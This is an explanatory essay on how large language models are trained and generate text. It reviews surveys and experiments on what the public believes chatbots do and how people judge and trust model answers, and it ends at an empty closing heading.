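# What the public thinks language models can do, and how "it just predicts the next word" shapes that view

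## How language models are trained, and what a description of one can be about

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for each piece of text that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built around such models. The best-known short description of these models is that they "just predict the next word", and it appears in very different kinds of sources. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), an experiment on how people see chatbots, the narrator of an explainer video tells participants that models "simply predict what word comes next". Tyler Austin Harper argued in The Atlantic in June 2025 that AI is a con, and wrote that models work by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". The journalist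 Kelsey Piper quotes that line to attack it in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026). Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the university textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that can predict the next word from the words before it.

"It just predicts the next word" is mostly accurate as a description of the engineering. People disagree about whether predicting the next word means a system cannot reason, plan or understand, and about whether hearing the description gives people a better or worse idea of what a chatbot can do. Answering either question requires some knowledge of how developers make these models, because the description fits only some parts of the process.

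### Tokens and pretraining

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words, so "next word" is a simplification. An algorithm chooses the vocabulary by frequency, so a common word usually gets its own token and a rare one is split into several. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary size at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens; most of the open models that the K2 Team describes in *K2-Horizon* (2026) have 250,624. Tokens and words nearly coincide in English but can differ more in other languages; Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a German title of twelve words. Until recently, chatbots miscounted the r's in "strawberry", which Barolo attributes to the model receiving the word as a few chunks rather than as separate letters.

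Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers gather a vast body of text and turn it into prediction exercises. Boris the Brave's *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* uses the example "The cat sat on the mat", which yields "The" with the answer "cat", then "The cat" with the answer "sat", and so on. For each exercise, the model returns a probability distribution, which assigns a number to every token in the vocabulary, with all the numbers adding up to one. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its calculations, to raise the probability of the right token. Nobody has to mark the model's answers because the text supplies the correct ones. Jurafsky and Martin compare the procedure to a game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described in 1951, in which a person guesses a hidden text letter by letter and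 hears the correct letter after each miss.

The K2 Team pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens and four smaller ones on about 22 trillion each. The data was web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. About 10 trillion of the tokens were synthetic, meaning the team's own software pipelines produced them, so "trained on the internet" is an incomplete description of these models.

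The quantity that pretraining lowers is the cross-entropy loss. At each position in a text, take the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss at that position is −log₂ p, and the loss for the whole text is the average over its T predictions:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log₂ p(tokenₜ₊₁ | token₁, …, tokenₜ)

With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits. If the model gave the three tokens that came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits, and the average loss is 2 bits per token. A model that had learned nothing and gave every token in a vocabulary of 250,624 the same probability would have a loss of about 18 bits per token. As Jurafsky and Martin show, the formula depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It has no term for truth or usefulness to a reader, which can affect the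 loss only insofar as they help with prediction, though good prediction requires a good deal of knowledge.

### From a prediction to a text

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a separate step picks one. Given "So long and thanks for", a toy model in Jurafsky and Martin with a vocabulary of four words assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Always picking the most probable token produces generic, repetitive text. Drawing at random according to the probabilities sometimes picks an absurd token, because a real vocabulary has many unlikely tokens and their probabilities add up. The usual compromise is a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. In the toy model, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95, while 100 makes the four words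 nearly equally likely.

The program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response. Two replies to the same question can differ even though the model has not changed.

### Base models

A base model is one that has only been pretrained, and few members of the public have ever used one. Piper installed the base version of OpenAI's GPT-2 on a laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". Instead of giving the answer, Rutherford B. Hayes, the model continued the sentence as if it came from a history book, with "and the first president ever to resign under fire" and then an invented career in Congress. When Piper added "answer in iambic pentameter", the model continued the instruction like any other text, producing more prose, this time about a Mrs. Taylor and her letters.

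GPT-2 is old and weak, as Piper admits, and that probably explains the made-up history, but it doesn't explain the failure to answer. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) gives a fairer comparison, between the base and finished versions of Ministral-3-8B, a model that the French company Mistral released in December 2025. When asked to list three causes of the First World War, the base version produced what looked like a page from a homework-help site, with user names and timestamps. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book on the later stages of training, explains why a base model may not answer a quiz question. In the training text, a quiz question is most often followed by another quiz question.

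The base model may still have the answer. Jurafsky and Martin point out that if the prompt looks like a list of questions and answers, asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and ends with "A:", a good language model will put a high probability on "Charles" and then on "Darwin". Whether the model gives the answer depends on what kind of document the prompt resembles.

### Post-training and the finished product

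Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with instruction tuning. Developers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with good responses, and train the model to predict each response token by token. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it is computed only on the response tokens.

The next stage is training on human preferences. People, or other models, compare two responses to the same prompt, and an algorithm raises the probability of the one they chose and lowers that of the other. The chosen response doesn't have to be good. In one example that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public dataset, the question is whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, and the answer chosen over a plain "Yes" is also false. They write that training on such pairs still seems to help, as long as the chosen answer is better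 than the rejected one.

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model attempts a problem in mathematics or programming, a program rather than a person checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The K2 Team trained five specialised versions of its largest model this way, in settings that included a search engine or a simulated user. It then merged them into one model and trained that model on another round of demonstrations.

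Post-training changes the same weights that pretraining set. Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that it is not a separate filter added to an unchanged model. Companies that sell chatbots disclose far less about how they train their models, but they follow the same two broad stages. Anthropic (2026), for example, reports that it pretrained Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, on large datasets and then put it through "substantial post-training".

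How much each stage contributes is less settled. Piper credits post-training with almost all the intelligent behaviour that users see, while the K2 Team writes that pretraining supplies most of the knowledge and the general command of language. These claims conflict less than they seem to, since a model's knowledge is of little use to someone who can't get an answer out of it. The stages are also becoming less distinct. Before any post-training, the K2 models went through a "mid-training" on about 1.9 trillion tokens. This used the ordinary next-token objective, but the text already included instructions and records of software agents at work. A base model of 2026 may therefore have been trained on many more examples of an assistant's replies than GPT-2 was.

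The model is one component of the product a person uses. The product puts a hidden set of instructions, the system prompt, before the user's message. It may also let the model call tools. The model writes a search query or command, and other software executes it and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Lin distinguishes several forms of memory: information in the weights, which is fixed after training; information in the current conversation; and information in outside stores such as user profiles, from which the product copies passages into the prompt. These additions greatly affect performance. Lin reports that on FreshQA, a test of factual questions, retrieving documents before answering improved the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 by 32.6–49.0%.

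### Four things a description can be about

With the whole process in view, it is possible to say what a description of a language model might describe:

- The training objective: the quantity that training pushes the model to improve. In pretraining this is the probability of the token that actually came next. In reinforcement learning it is a score for a whole response.
- The way output is produced: one token at a time, each chosen from a distribution and added to the text.
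- The learned mechanism: the computation that the trained weights carry out between taking in the text and returning the distribution. Nobody wrote it by hand.
- The behaviour: what the system does in use, including what it gets right, what it gets wrong and what it does with its tools.

The next-word account accurately describes how both base models and chatbots produce output. Jurafsky and Martin write that "it's all just predicting tokens", and they extend this to agents, whose actions are also tokens that the model can generate. The exceptions are minor so far. Boris the Brave notes that diffusion models do not write their tokens in sequence, but they are less popular for chatbots.

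"It just predicts the next word" accurately describes the training objective in pretraining and in instruction tuning, which scores tokens in the same way. It does not describe reinforcement learning, where, as Boris the Brave explains, the developers let the model write a complete response, score the response as a whole and adjust the weights accordingly. The finished model still returns a probability for each possible next token, but those probabilities are no longer a forecast of what some writer would have put next, so "predict" describes them only loosely.

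The next-word account does not describe the mechanism a model learns. The simplest language models, called n-gram models, count how often words occur in various orders, and a student can build a small one by hand. They also predict the next word, and they generate text by the same loop as larger models. Because the account is equally true of a table of word counts and a network with hundreds of billions of weights, nobody can use it to determine which of the two is at work, or what the larger one computes.

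Boris the Brave compares producing output one step at a time to driving a car. A driver can only make one turn after another, yet a list of turns leaves out the destination and the route the driver had in mind. The comparison shows that a process that looks further ahead can still produce its output in single steps, but it does not prove that language models have anything like a route in mind. Settling that question requires examining the mechanism itself. A full account of the training would not be enough. The University of New Mexico guide explains every stage and then notes that knowing all of this does not explain why a particular model does what it does.

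Behaviour is also a separate matter. GPT-2 and Claude both write one token at a time, but only Claude will tell you who was president in 1880. Some expectations about behaviour, such as certain kinds of error, do follow from the training objective, but they need further argument and evidence.

### Folk theories

People rarely distinguish between these four things, and most have no practical reason to. They rely on what researchers call a folk theory, an informal and partial explanation that helps them make sense of a technology and decide how to use it. They may never have put this theory into words. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up answers has more reason to trust it with a date or a quotation than someone who thinks it guesses words.

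"Folk", Lin writes, refers to the kind of explanation, not the sophistication of the person who gives it, and researchers and policymakers can hold an informal account alongside a technical one. Several of the slogans in Lin's catalogue of misconceptions began as limited, careful points. For instance, when the writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT "a blurry JPEG of the web" in 2023, he was drawing an analogy with image compression. Such phrases become folk theories when people drop the original purpose and use them as accounts of the whole system. The same can happen to the next-word account, even among people with technical training. An engineer who knows the loss function by heart may still treat it as a description of what the weights compute.

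## What people think happens inside a chatbot

Many Americans think a chatbot looks up its answers. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what an AI system is doing when it responds to a prompt. The most common answer, chosen by 45%, was "looking up the exact answer in a database". Next-word prediction, described as "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned", came second with 28%. Another 21% thought the system follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer.

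The pollsters weighted the sample to represent the adult population and gave a margin of error of 3.2 points. Their report was mostly about attitudes to AI, but they also published the full dataset. In *How do people think AI works?*, the education researcher Mishra (2026) used that dataset to work out what people believe about how AI works. The table gives the four questions Mishra reports. Where a row adds up to less than 100%, other responses make up the rest.

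| Question | Answer that Mishra counts as correct | Other answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What do chatbots mainly do? | Write and answer questions with text: 86% | Play video games: 5%; control robots: 5%; manage spreadsheets: 4% |
| How did AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text: 39% | Programmers wrote down rules: 33%; people typed in answers to millions of questions: 23% |
| What is it doing when it responds? | Guessing the next words from learned patterns: 28% | Looking up the exact answer: 45%; following a script: 21%; a person writes the answer: 6% |
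| What is a "hallucination"? | The AI makes something up: 51% | It creates images in its mind: 21%; too many questions overwhelm it: 18% |

Nearly everyone knows what a chatbot is for, but far fewer know how it learned to write or how it produces a reply. The idea that programmers wrote the rules is reasonable, since it is true of most other software. Older respondents tended to choose this answer, while Gen Z, the youngest adults, were the most likely to choose the answer about reading. The confusion of chatbots with search engines also appears in user studies that Lin cites, in which people mix up generating a text with searching for one.

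Only a minority of the public holds the next-word account. There is some indirect evidence that this minority is better informed than the rest. College graduates and frequent users did better on the question about learning to write, and graduates also did better on the one about hallucination. But regular users did no better than anyone else on the question of what happens when a chatbot responds. Among them, 27% chose the next-word account and 44% chose the database. Only about 30% of the sample used chatbots even sometimes, so there were at most 700 regular users, and the margin of error for them is around six points or more. That margin could hide a small advantage, but not a large one.

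Using a chatbot doesn't teach people how it works, which isn't very surprising. Chatbots usually display their replies a few words at a time, which reflects how they produce them, but a program displaying a stored answer could look the same. People who say that chatbots predict the next word have probably read or heard it somewhere.

Mishra concludes from the last question that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up. That seems too strong, because answering the question requires knowing jargon. Someone who has caught ChatGPT making up a book, but has never seen the word "hallucination" used this way, could reasonably guess that it has to do with mental images. Mishra is also surprised that non-users did slightly better than users on this question, by 52% to 49%, but a three-point gap is too small to need an explanation.

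### What a correct answer measures

The next-word answer is the correct one of the four, but people who choose it may have very different ideas of how a model makes its predictions. One may picture a table of word counts, while another may think a model has to work out a good deal about a murder mystery before it can predict the culprit's name. These two people disagree about much of what matters in the debate over what language models can do, yet pollsters count both as correct. So the 28% is best read as the share of people who recognise the phrase.

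The wrong answers are also hard to interpret. By 2025 many chatbots could search the web before replying and list the pages they had used. "Looking up the exact answer in a database" is still a poor description of that, but a person who had watched a chatbot list its sources might well pick it as the closest of the four options, since none of them said that a chatbot sometimes searches and then writes. Some answers were probably careless. About 5% of the sample said that chatbots mainly play video games, so the survey is weak evidence that 6% of Americans sincerely believe a hidden person types the replies.

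Researchers outside the United States also count next-word prediction as a correct answer. For *Exploring temporal and cross-national patterns*, Greussing, Guenther and colleagues surveyed 4,320 adults in 2023 and 4,449 in 2024 in Australia, Denmark, Germany, Israel, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States, using online panels with quotas for age, gender and education. Respondents earn one point for marking as true the statement that systems like ChatGPT "calculate the probability of the next words one after another", and another for agreeing that the systems consider the context of the conversation so far. This format improves on the Searchlight question by letting people accept several descriptions at once or answer "I don't know", but it still doesn't show what they take "calculate" to involve.

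An answer key can also be wrong or go out of date. In 2023 the same questionnaire gave a point for agreeing that AI technologies take words literally and do not consider irony or metaphor. A respondent who disagreed because they had seen ChatGPT explain a metaphor would have been marked wrong. In 2024 the researchers replaced the statement with one about recognising patterns in training data.

The researchers who design these studies sometimes make claims that go well beyond describing the mechanism. Greussing and colleagues write that generative AI relies on patterns in its training data "while lacking actual understanding of these responses". CNTI, a research centre for news and technology, interviewed chatbot users for its report *Where Information Comes From*. Its staff correct the interviewees' talk of "thinking" by saying that chatbots answer from patterns and "not based on reasoning".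 Both groups treat a claim about what the system cannot do as part of the technical description, but a respondent could doubt that claim and still understand how chatbots work.

Some survey questions test only vocabulary. In April 2026 the polling firm YouGov found that 34% of Americans, and 41% of those who use AI daily, could say what "LLM" stands for. The share was 60% in Gen Z and 18% among Baby Boomers. The journalist Taylor Lorenz responded to this result by saying that nobody needs to know what the letters stand for to use an LLM.

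### Knowledge, use and confidence

In the seven-country survey, users knew more than non-users about how AI works, which is the subject of six of the nine statements. In 2024, people who regularly used ChatGPT to look for scientific information got an average of 4.4 of the six right, compared with 4.2 for other regular ChatGPT users and 3.5 for non-users. This is consistent with the Searchlight result, because the next-word statement is only one of the six and most of the others are about AI in general. Scores had risen slightly since 2023, but the change of statement may account for some of the increase.

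The other three statements are about reliability, and all are false: AI decisions are always free of bias, chatbots use only trustworthy sources, and chatbots' answers are always true. Taiwanese respondents who used ChatGPT to search for science information had the highest score of any country on how AI works (4.6 out of 6) and the lowest on reliability (1.2 out of 3). Danes who used ChatGPT in the same way scored 4.1 and 2.3. The Taiwanese users also trusted generative AI more, rating their trust at 4.0 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.2 for the Danes.

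Taiwanese non-users scored 0.8 on reliability, below the 1.5 expected from random guessing. They may have often answered "I don't know", but their trust score of 3.9 suggests they really believe chatbots are reliable. These are group averages, and translation may have affected them. Still, they show that knowing how chatbots generate text does not always go with knowing how reliable they are. This counts against the idea, shared by Mishra and many teachers of AI literacy, that learning how chatbots generate text teaches people to distrust them.

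The most recent American figures are from July 2026, in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, which summarizes an online survey of 5,154 adults. In the survey, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. Respondents also judged 12 statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate. Their average score was 48%, which is no better than guessing if they had to choose one or the other. Daily users scored 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics.

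Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the report, takes this to mean that using AI raises confidence much faster than knowledge. That is plausible, but a single survey can't rule out that confident people are more likely to start using AI. The researchers also recruited participants to fill quotas, not at random, and then reweighted the sample. Still, daily users scored almost the same as everyone else, which agrees with what Mishra found a year earlier.

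Knowing how the mechanism works may still help people judge what a chatbot can do. In *GenAI-101*, a survey of 568 undergraduates, students who knew more about how generative AI works also estimated its abilities more accurately. This is a correlation among university students, who may also differ in other ways, such as how much they read about technology.

### The comparisons people choose

Closed questions limit people to the answers a pollster thought of. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) avoided this by asking for a metaphor. Between May 2023 and August 2024 they recruited 12,933 Americans, about a thousand a month, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They asked each person "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" and had them complete the sentence "AI is like …". They told participants that they were interested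 in how people were thinking, not in accuracy. They also disabled copying and pasting, and threw out 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's own.

Software then grouped the remaining 11,790 or so answers by meaning, and the team merged the groups by hand into 20 "dominant metaphors". The largest were:

- a tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10%)
- a brain capable of reasoning (10%)
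- a search engine (9%)
- an assistant (8%)
- a robot (8%)
- a computer with enhanced powers (7%)
- a library or encyclopedia (5%)

Smaller groups compared AI to a genie, a mirror, a child, a teacher, a friend, a god and, in 0.5% of answers, a thief. Equal numbers of people chose a brain and a tool, so the public has no single picture of AI that an explanation based on next-word prediction could confirm or correct. One participant did write that AI was "a computer predicting the next word" and had "no understanding", which conflates what a model outputs with how it works. But such answers were too rare to form one of the 20 groups, even though the question asked how AI works.

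The metaphors "search engine" and "library" are rough theories of how a chatbot works, and one participant's version, "if google pretended to be a human", is quite precise. "Assistant" and "friend" describe how a chatbot behaves or the role it plays for its user, so a person who calls AI an assistant could also believe that it searches a database, follows a script or predicts the next word.

The share of people who seem to think of AI as a search engine depends heavily on the question. In the Searchlight survey, 45% chose the database from a list of answers, while 9% of Cheng and colleagues' participants came up with a search engine on their own. For *What do Americans think AI is?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI, and only 3% named search engines. The questions and samples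 differed, so the figures need not match, but the drop suggests that many of the 45% had no firm theory before they saw the list.

Cheng and colleagues asked about "AI", so some of their participants' metaphors presumably describe science-fiction robots or programs that make pictures rather than chatbots like ChatGPT. In the February 2026 Pew survey, about three in ten respondents thought first of chatbots when they thought of AI, while 8% thought of robots and science fiction and 7% of images and videos.

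During the study, people increasingly compared AI to a teacher, a friend, an assistant, a child, a robot or a god. They became less likely to compare it to a computer, a search engine, a mirror or a "synthesizer", meaning something that combines existing elements. Cheng and colleagues also scored every answer for human-likeness, warmth and competence. They measured human-likeness by using a language model to calculate whether "he" or "she" would be more probable than "it" in place of "AI". They measured warmth and competence by how close an answer's meaning was to lists of words that people associate with each quality. Human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%.

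These scores are crude. In the researchers' examples, "It grinds my gears" counts as warm, and so does the remark about predicting the next word. Averages over a thousand answers a month can still show a real trend, and the metaphor counts show the same one. But the data end in August 2024, when 28% of Americans had heard a lot about chatbots, according to Gottfried and colleagues. By February 2026 that share had risen to 44%, so the mix of metaphors may well have changed again.

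The best single predictor of how much participants trusted AI was how often they used it, followed closely by the warmth and competence of their metaphor. People who compared AI to a brain or a god trusted it more than others did, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less. The effects were modest, with demographics and frequency of use explaining 12% of the variation in trust, the choice of metaphor adding 3 percentage points, and the three scores adding another 6.

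Cheng and colleagues warn that these findings don't establish cause and effect. People may trust AI because it seems like a wise friend, or they may call it a wise friend after months of good experiences. Everyone also wrote a metaphor just before answering the questions about trust, which could have influenced their answers.

### Where theories come from and how people act on them

*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) analysed focus groups about chatbots like ChatGPT. Participants had folk theories about where a chatbot's knowledge comes from and how the chatbot works, what it is like, and what to expect of it. They built these theories from their own experience with chatbots, analogies with familiar objects, and their interpretation of terms such as "machine learning". Someone who hears that a chatbot "predicts the next word" has to interpret that phrase too, and will probably do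 so with the help of something familiar, such as the word suggestions on a phone.

Li and colleagues conclude that folk theories shape the strategies people develop for using chatbots. The CNTI interviews show more concretely how this happens. The centre's researchers talked to people in the United States and India who follow the news and use a chatbot at least once a week, and watched them use one on a shared screen. One Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library" that picks up information stored by humans. Others thought chatbots collect data from Google and YouTube, and one used Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, to avoid "one-sided opinions" from officials and news channels. People with this theory see a chatbot as a neutral collector of existing knowledge, so they have little reason to check its work.

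Many interviewees also talked about what a chatbot "thinks" or has "read". Some used the words only as shorthand, but others assumed that the chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to, so its answer would match them. Whether people picture the chatbot as a library or a reader, they take a list of sources as proof of accuracy and rarely open the links. Interviewees did check answers that contradicted what they already believed, or when a mistake would be serious, as with legal procedures. They most often did this by comparing the answers of two chatbots, which is a weak test if both have learned the same error.

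In these examples, people's behaviour fits their theory of chatbots, but people may also find a theory afterwards to justify what they already do. One American told CNTI that there was no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to", which doesn't seem to follow from any theory of chatbots.

People may trust a chatbot system more when they have a simpler idea of how it works. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed people for *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* about the wider systems around chatbots, such as Google's own services around Gemini or outside developers' additions to ChatGPT. Participants had simpler ideas of the systems with outside developers, and they trusted those systems more and had fewer concerns about them. Interviews can't establish whether the simpler ideas or the trust came first.

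Theories about errors can also keep people from using chatbots. For *Error Imaginations*, Knor (2025) held two focus groups with 24 German university students and showed them mock chatbot replies to political questions. Some replies contained factual errors, and others refused to answer. The students blamed errors on technical limitations or user mistakes. They also feared that a chatbot could manipulate them without their noticing, and imagined that its errors would directly change what other people believe. Most had never used a chatbot for political information, and expecting errors gave them a reason not to start. Knor points out that people who stay away can't check this expectation against the errors chatbots really make.

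Most of CNTI's interviewees, by contrast, had received wrong answers and carried on, often correcting the chatbot gently and trying again. But CNTI recruited only people who use chatbots every week, which excluded anyone who had given up on them after a bad answer, so the interviews can't show that real errors bother people less than imagined ones. Small studies like these are useful for finding ideas that pollsters wouldn't have thought to ask about, such as blaming the user for the machine's mistake. They can't show how common an idea is, and participants in a focus group also hear and adopt one another's explanations.

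## How people judge what a language model can do

A person deciding whether to trust a chatbot with a tax question has probably asked it other things and remembers how well it answered. So they usually have more to judge by than a theory of how chatbots work. They guess how good the next answer will be from the ones they have seen, as they would with a new colleague.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses the term "human generalization function" for the way people guess what else a model can do from the answers they have seen. For example, someone who sees a model answer college physics questions may expect it to manage elementary mathematics, but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature. These inferences would be sensible about a person but are less reliable for a language model, because its strengths and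 weaknesses aren't related in the same way.

### From one answer to the next

Vafa and colleagues recruited people through Prolific and showed each of them 15 pairs of questions. Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered the other question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and from 22 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark designed to be difficult for models. The researchers didn't name any model, so participants couldn't rely on a model's reputation.

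For most randomly chosen pairs, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would lead people to change it, and mostly asked about those. In the resulting 18,972 examples, people change their estimates more often than they would for randomly chosen pairs.

People generalise in fairly consistent ways. The researchers tested this by trying to predict which pairs would change people's minds. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair that did change people's minds gets a higher score than one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. BERT reached 0.81 on new pairs, while a rule based only on whether the model's earlier answer was right reached 0.60.

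A model's wrong answers affect people's view of it more than its right ones. People are unlikely to change their view of whether a model can answer a hard chemistry question after it correctly answers a basic question about colour, but they are more likely to if it gets the colour question wrong. On 10,000 random pairs of questions, BERT predicted a change of mind 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

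These habits matter because people choose what to use a model for. A benchmark gives every model the same questions, but in practice someone who overestimates a model will give it work it can't do. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user might correctly conclude that the first model is good only for arithmetic. The same user might see the second solve a multivariable problem and give it all their mathematics. If that work is divided equally between the three subjects, the second model gets a third of it wrong. The first makes no mistakes on its work, although the second can do everything the first can.

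To look for this effect in real models, the researchers compared the answers of eight models with the expectations that BERT predicted people would have. Let b be a person's belief that the model will be right, and let y be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score for one question is:

score = y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

The researchers divide the average by its highest possible value, so it falls between 0 and 1. The weight α reflects how serious mistakes are. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when they are at least α/(1 + α) sure it is right, which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The table gives the results for four of the eight models.

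| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, matches people's expectations best when mistakes matter little and worst when they matter a great deal. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

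The reversal is small, though, and the way the score is calculated limits what can be concluded from it. When α is 99, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, so the score is roughly the average doubt people had about those answers. A score of about 0.38 means that people would have given GPT-4 a roughly 60% chance of being right on questions it went on to get wrong. The figure for Alpaca is almost the same. This average hardly depends on how many answers were wrong, and someone who asked both models the same questions would still see fewer mistakes from GPT-4. The results support the more modest conclusion that people are no better at anticipating a strong model's errors than a weak one's. That is still a problem if they give the strong model more important work.

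The errors people failed to anticipate were often strange by human standards. Llama-2 solved a problem about saving and consumption but got basic arithmetic wrong. It answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy but failed to identify which of two short stories described something clearly wrong.

### Why easy mistakes count for so much

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people assume whatever is hard for humans is also hard for AI. People who are good at mathematics rarely fail easy problems, so failing one is strong evidence of low ability, and solving a hard problem is likewise strong evidence of high ability. If a model's failures have little to do with how hard a problem is for humans, both inferences are unreliable.

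They tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. People got 67% right on average, and ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, got 82%. ChatGPT was no more likely to fail the problems that people found hard, but participants expected it to be. For every 10-percentage-point rise in the human failure rate on a problem, they lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chance of solving it by about 3 points, compared with about 6.5 points for a randomly chosen person.

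People lost more confidence in ChatGPT when they saw it fail a problem that was easy for humans than when they saw it fail a hard one, and they gained more when they saw it solve a hard problem than an easy one.

More experience corrects this only partly. In another experiment, 117 people each made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Humans were right on 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI was right on 66% of each, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55% of participants found this policy and 34% ended up choosing the AI for everything. When the researchers presented the same AI as a "black box" with no human features, 73% found the best policy and 15% chose the AI for everything.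 Fewer than 60 people saw each version, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Choosing the AI for everything makes sense to someone who thinks ability is a single quantity, because they would expect an AI that beats people at hard problems to beat them at easy ones too. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports the same assumption from a different experiment, in which people expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't. They also tended to overestimate AI compared with themselves.

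People can also give up on a good system because its mistakes look stupid. Dreyfuss and Raux studied Dewey, a parenting-advice chatbot whose answers are mostly very useful, though it sometimes misreads a question. They showed about 900 current or expecting parents real conversations in which the answer was useless. Some parents saw mistakes that a person might make, and others saw mistakes that no person would make. To illustrate the difference, the researchers give the example of a question about which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat would be the first kind of mistake, and a discussion of baby food would be the second. A separate group of parents had rated both kinds of answer as equally useless.

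Parents who saw the stranger mistakes lost far more trust in the chatbot, Dewey, than those who saw the more human ones. Afterwards, 39% of them chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Only about six people in the first group (1.3%) and about fifteen in the second (3.3%) went on to use Dewey, so the effect on actual use is much less certain than the effect on trust.

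People tend to expect language models to make the choices humans would, as well as to find the same tasks difficult. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose when instructed to act on a user's behalf. On average, their predictions were closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In the experiments described so far, people predicted answers they hadn't seen. Often, though, a user can already see the answer and must decide whether to believe it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people and models do this.

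A model's probabilities carry some information about whether its answer is right. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used the probability that GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM2 gave to the letter it chose. For trivia questions, they asked a version of GPT-4o whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Participants did not see these probabilities. They read the question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

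The researchers again used AUC, here the probability that a correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than an incorrect one. The models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. The probabilities contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the models' explanations conveyed little of it to participants.

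Participants also thought the multiple-choice answers were more accurate than they were. This finding partly depends on the researchers' choice of questions, which they picked to cover a wide range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. A participant used to easier, everyday questions would expect better. This difference in difficulty can't explain the low AUC as easily, because AUC measures whether people give right answers more credit than wrong ones, regardless of their overall level of trust.

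Participants' lack of expertise probably helps to explain it. They accepted the model's multiple-choice answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right 39% of the time. A doctor reading answers to medical questions would presumably do better, but people often ask chatbots about things they don't know.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length and wording of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, its short ones had 34, and the shortest replies were a single sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Longer explanations made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for single sentences).

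Wording also had a large effect on trust. People trusted an answer least when it began with "I am not sure", more with "I am somewhat sure", and most with "I am sure". When the researchers kept only the cases where this wording happened to match the model's internal probability, people's confidence was closer to the truth, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers didn't improve, since a non-expert can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one.

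Steyvers and colleagues tested 301 people with models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models make fewer errors on questions like these and may express doubt differently, so the size of the gap has probably changed. But users still can't see the probabilities behind an answer unless the product displays them or the text reflects them.

### How intelligent users think models are

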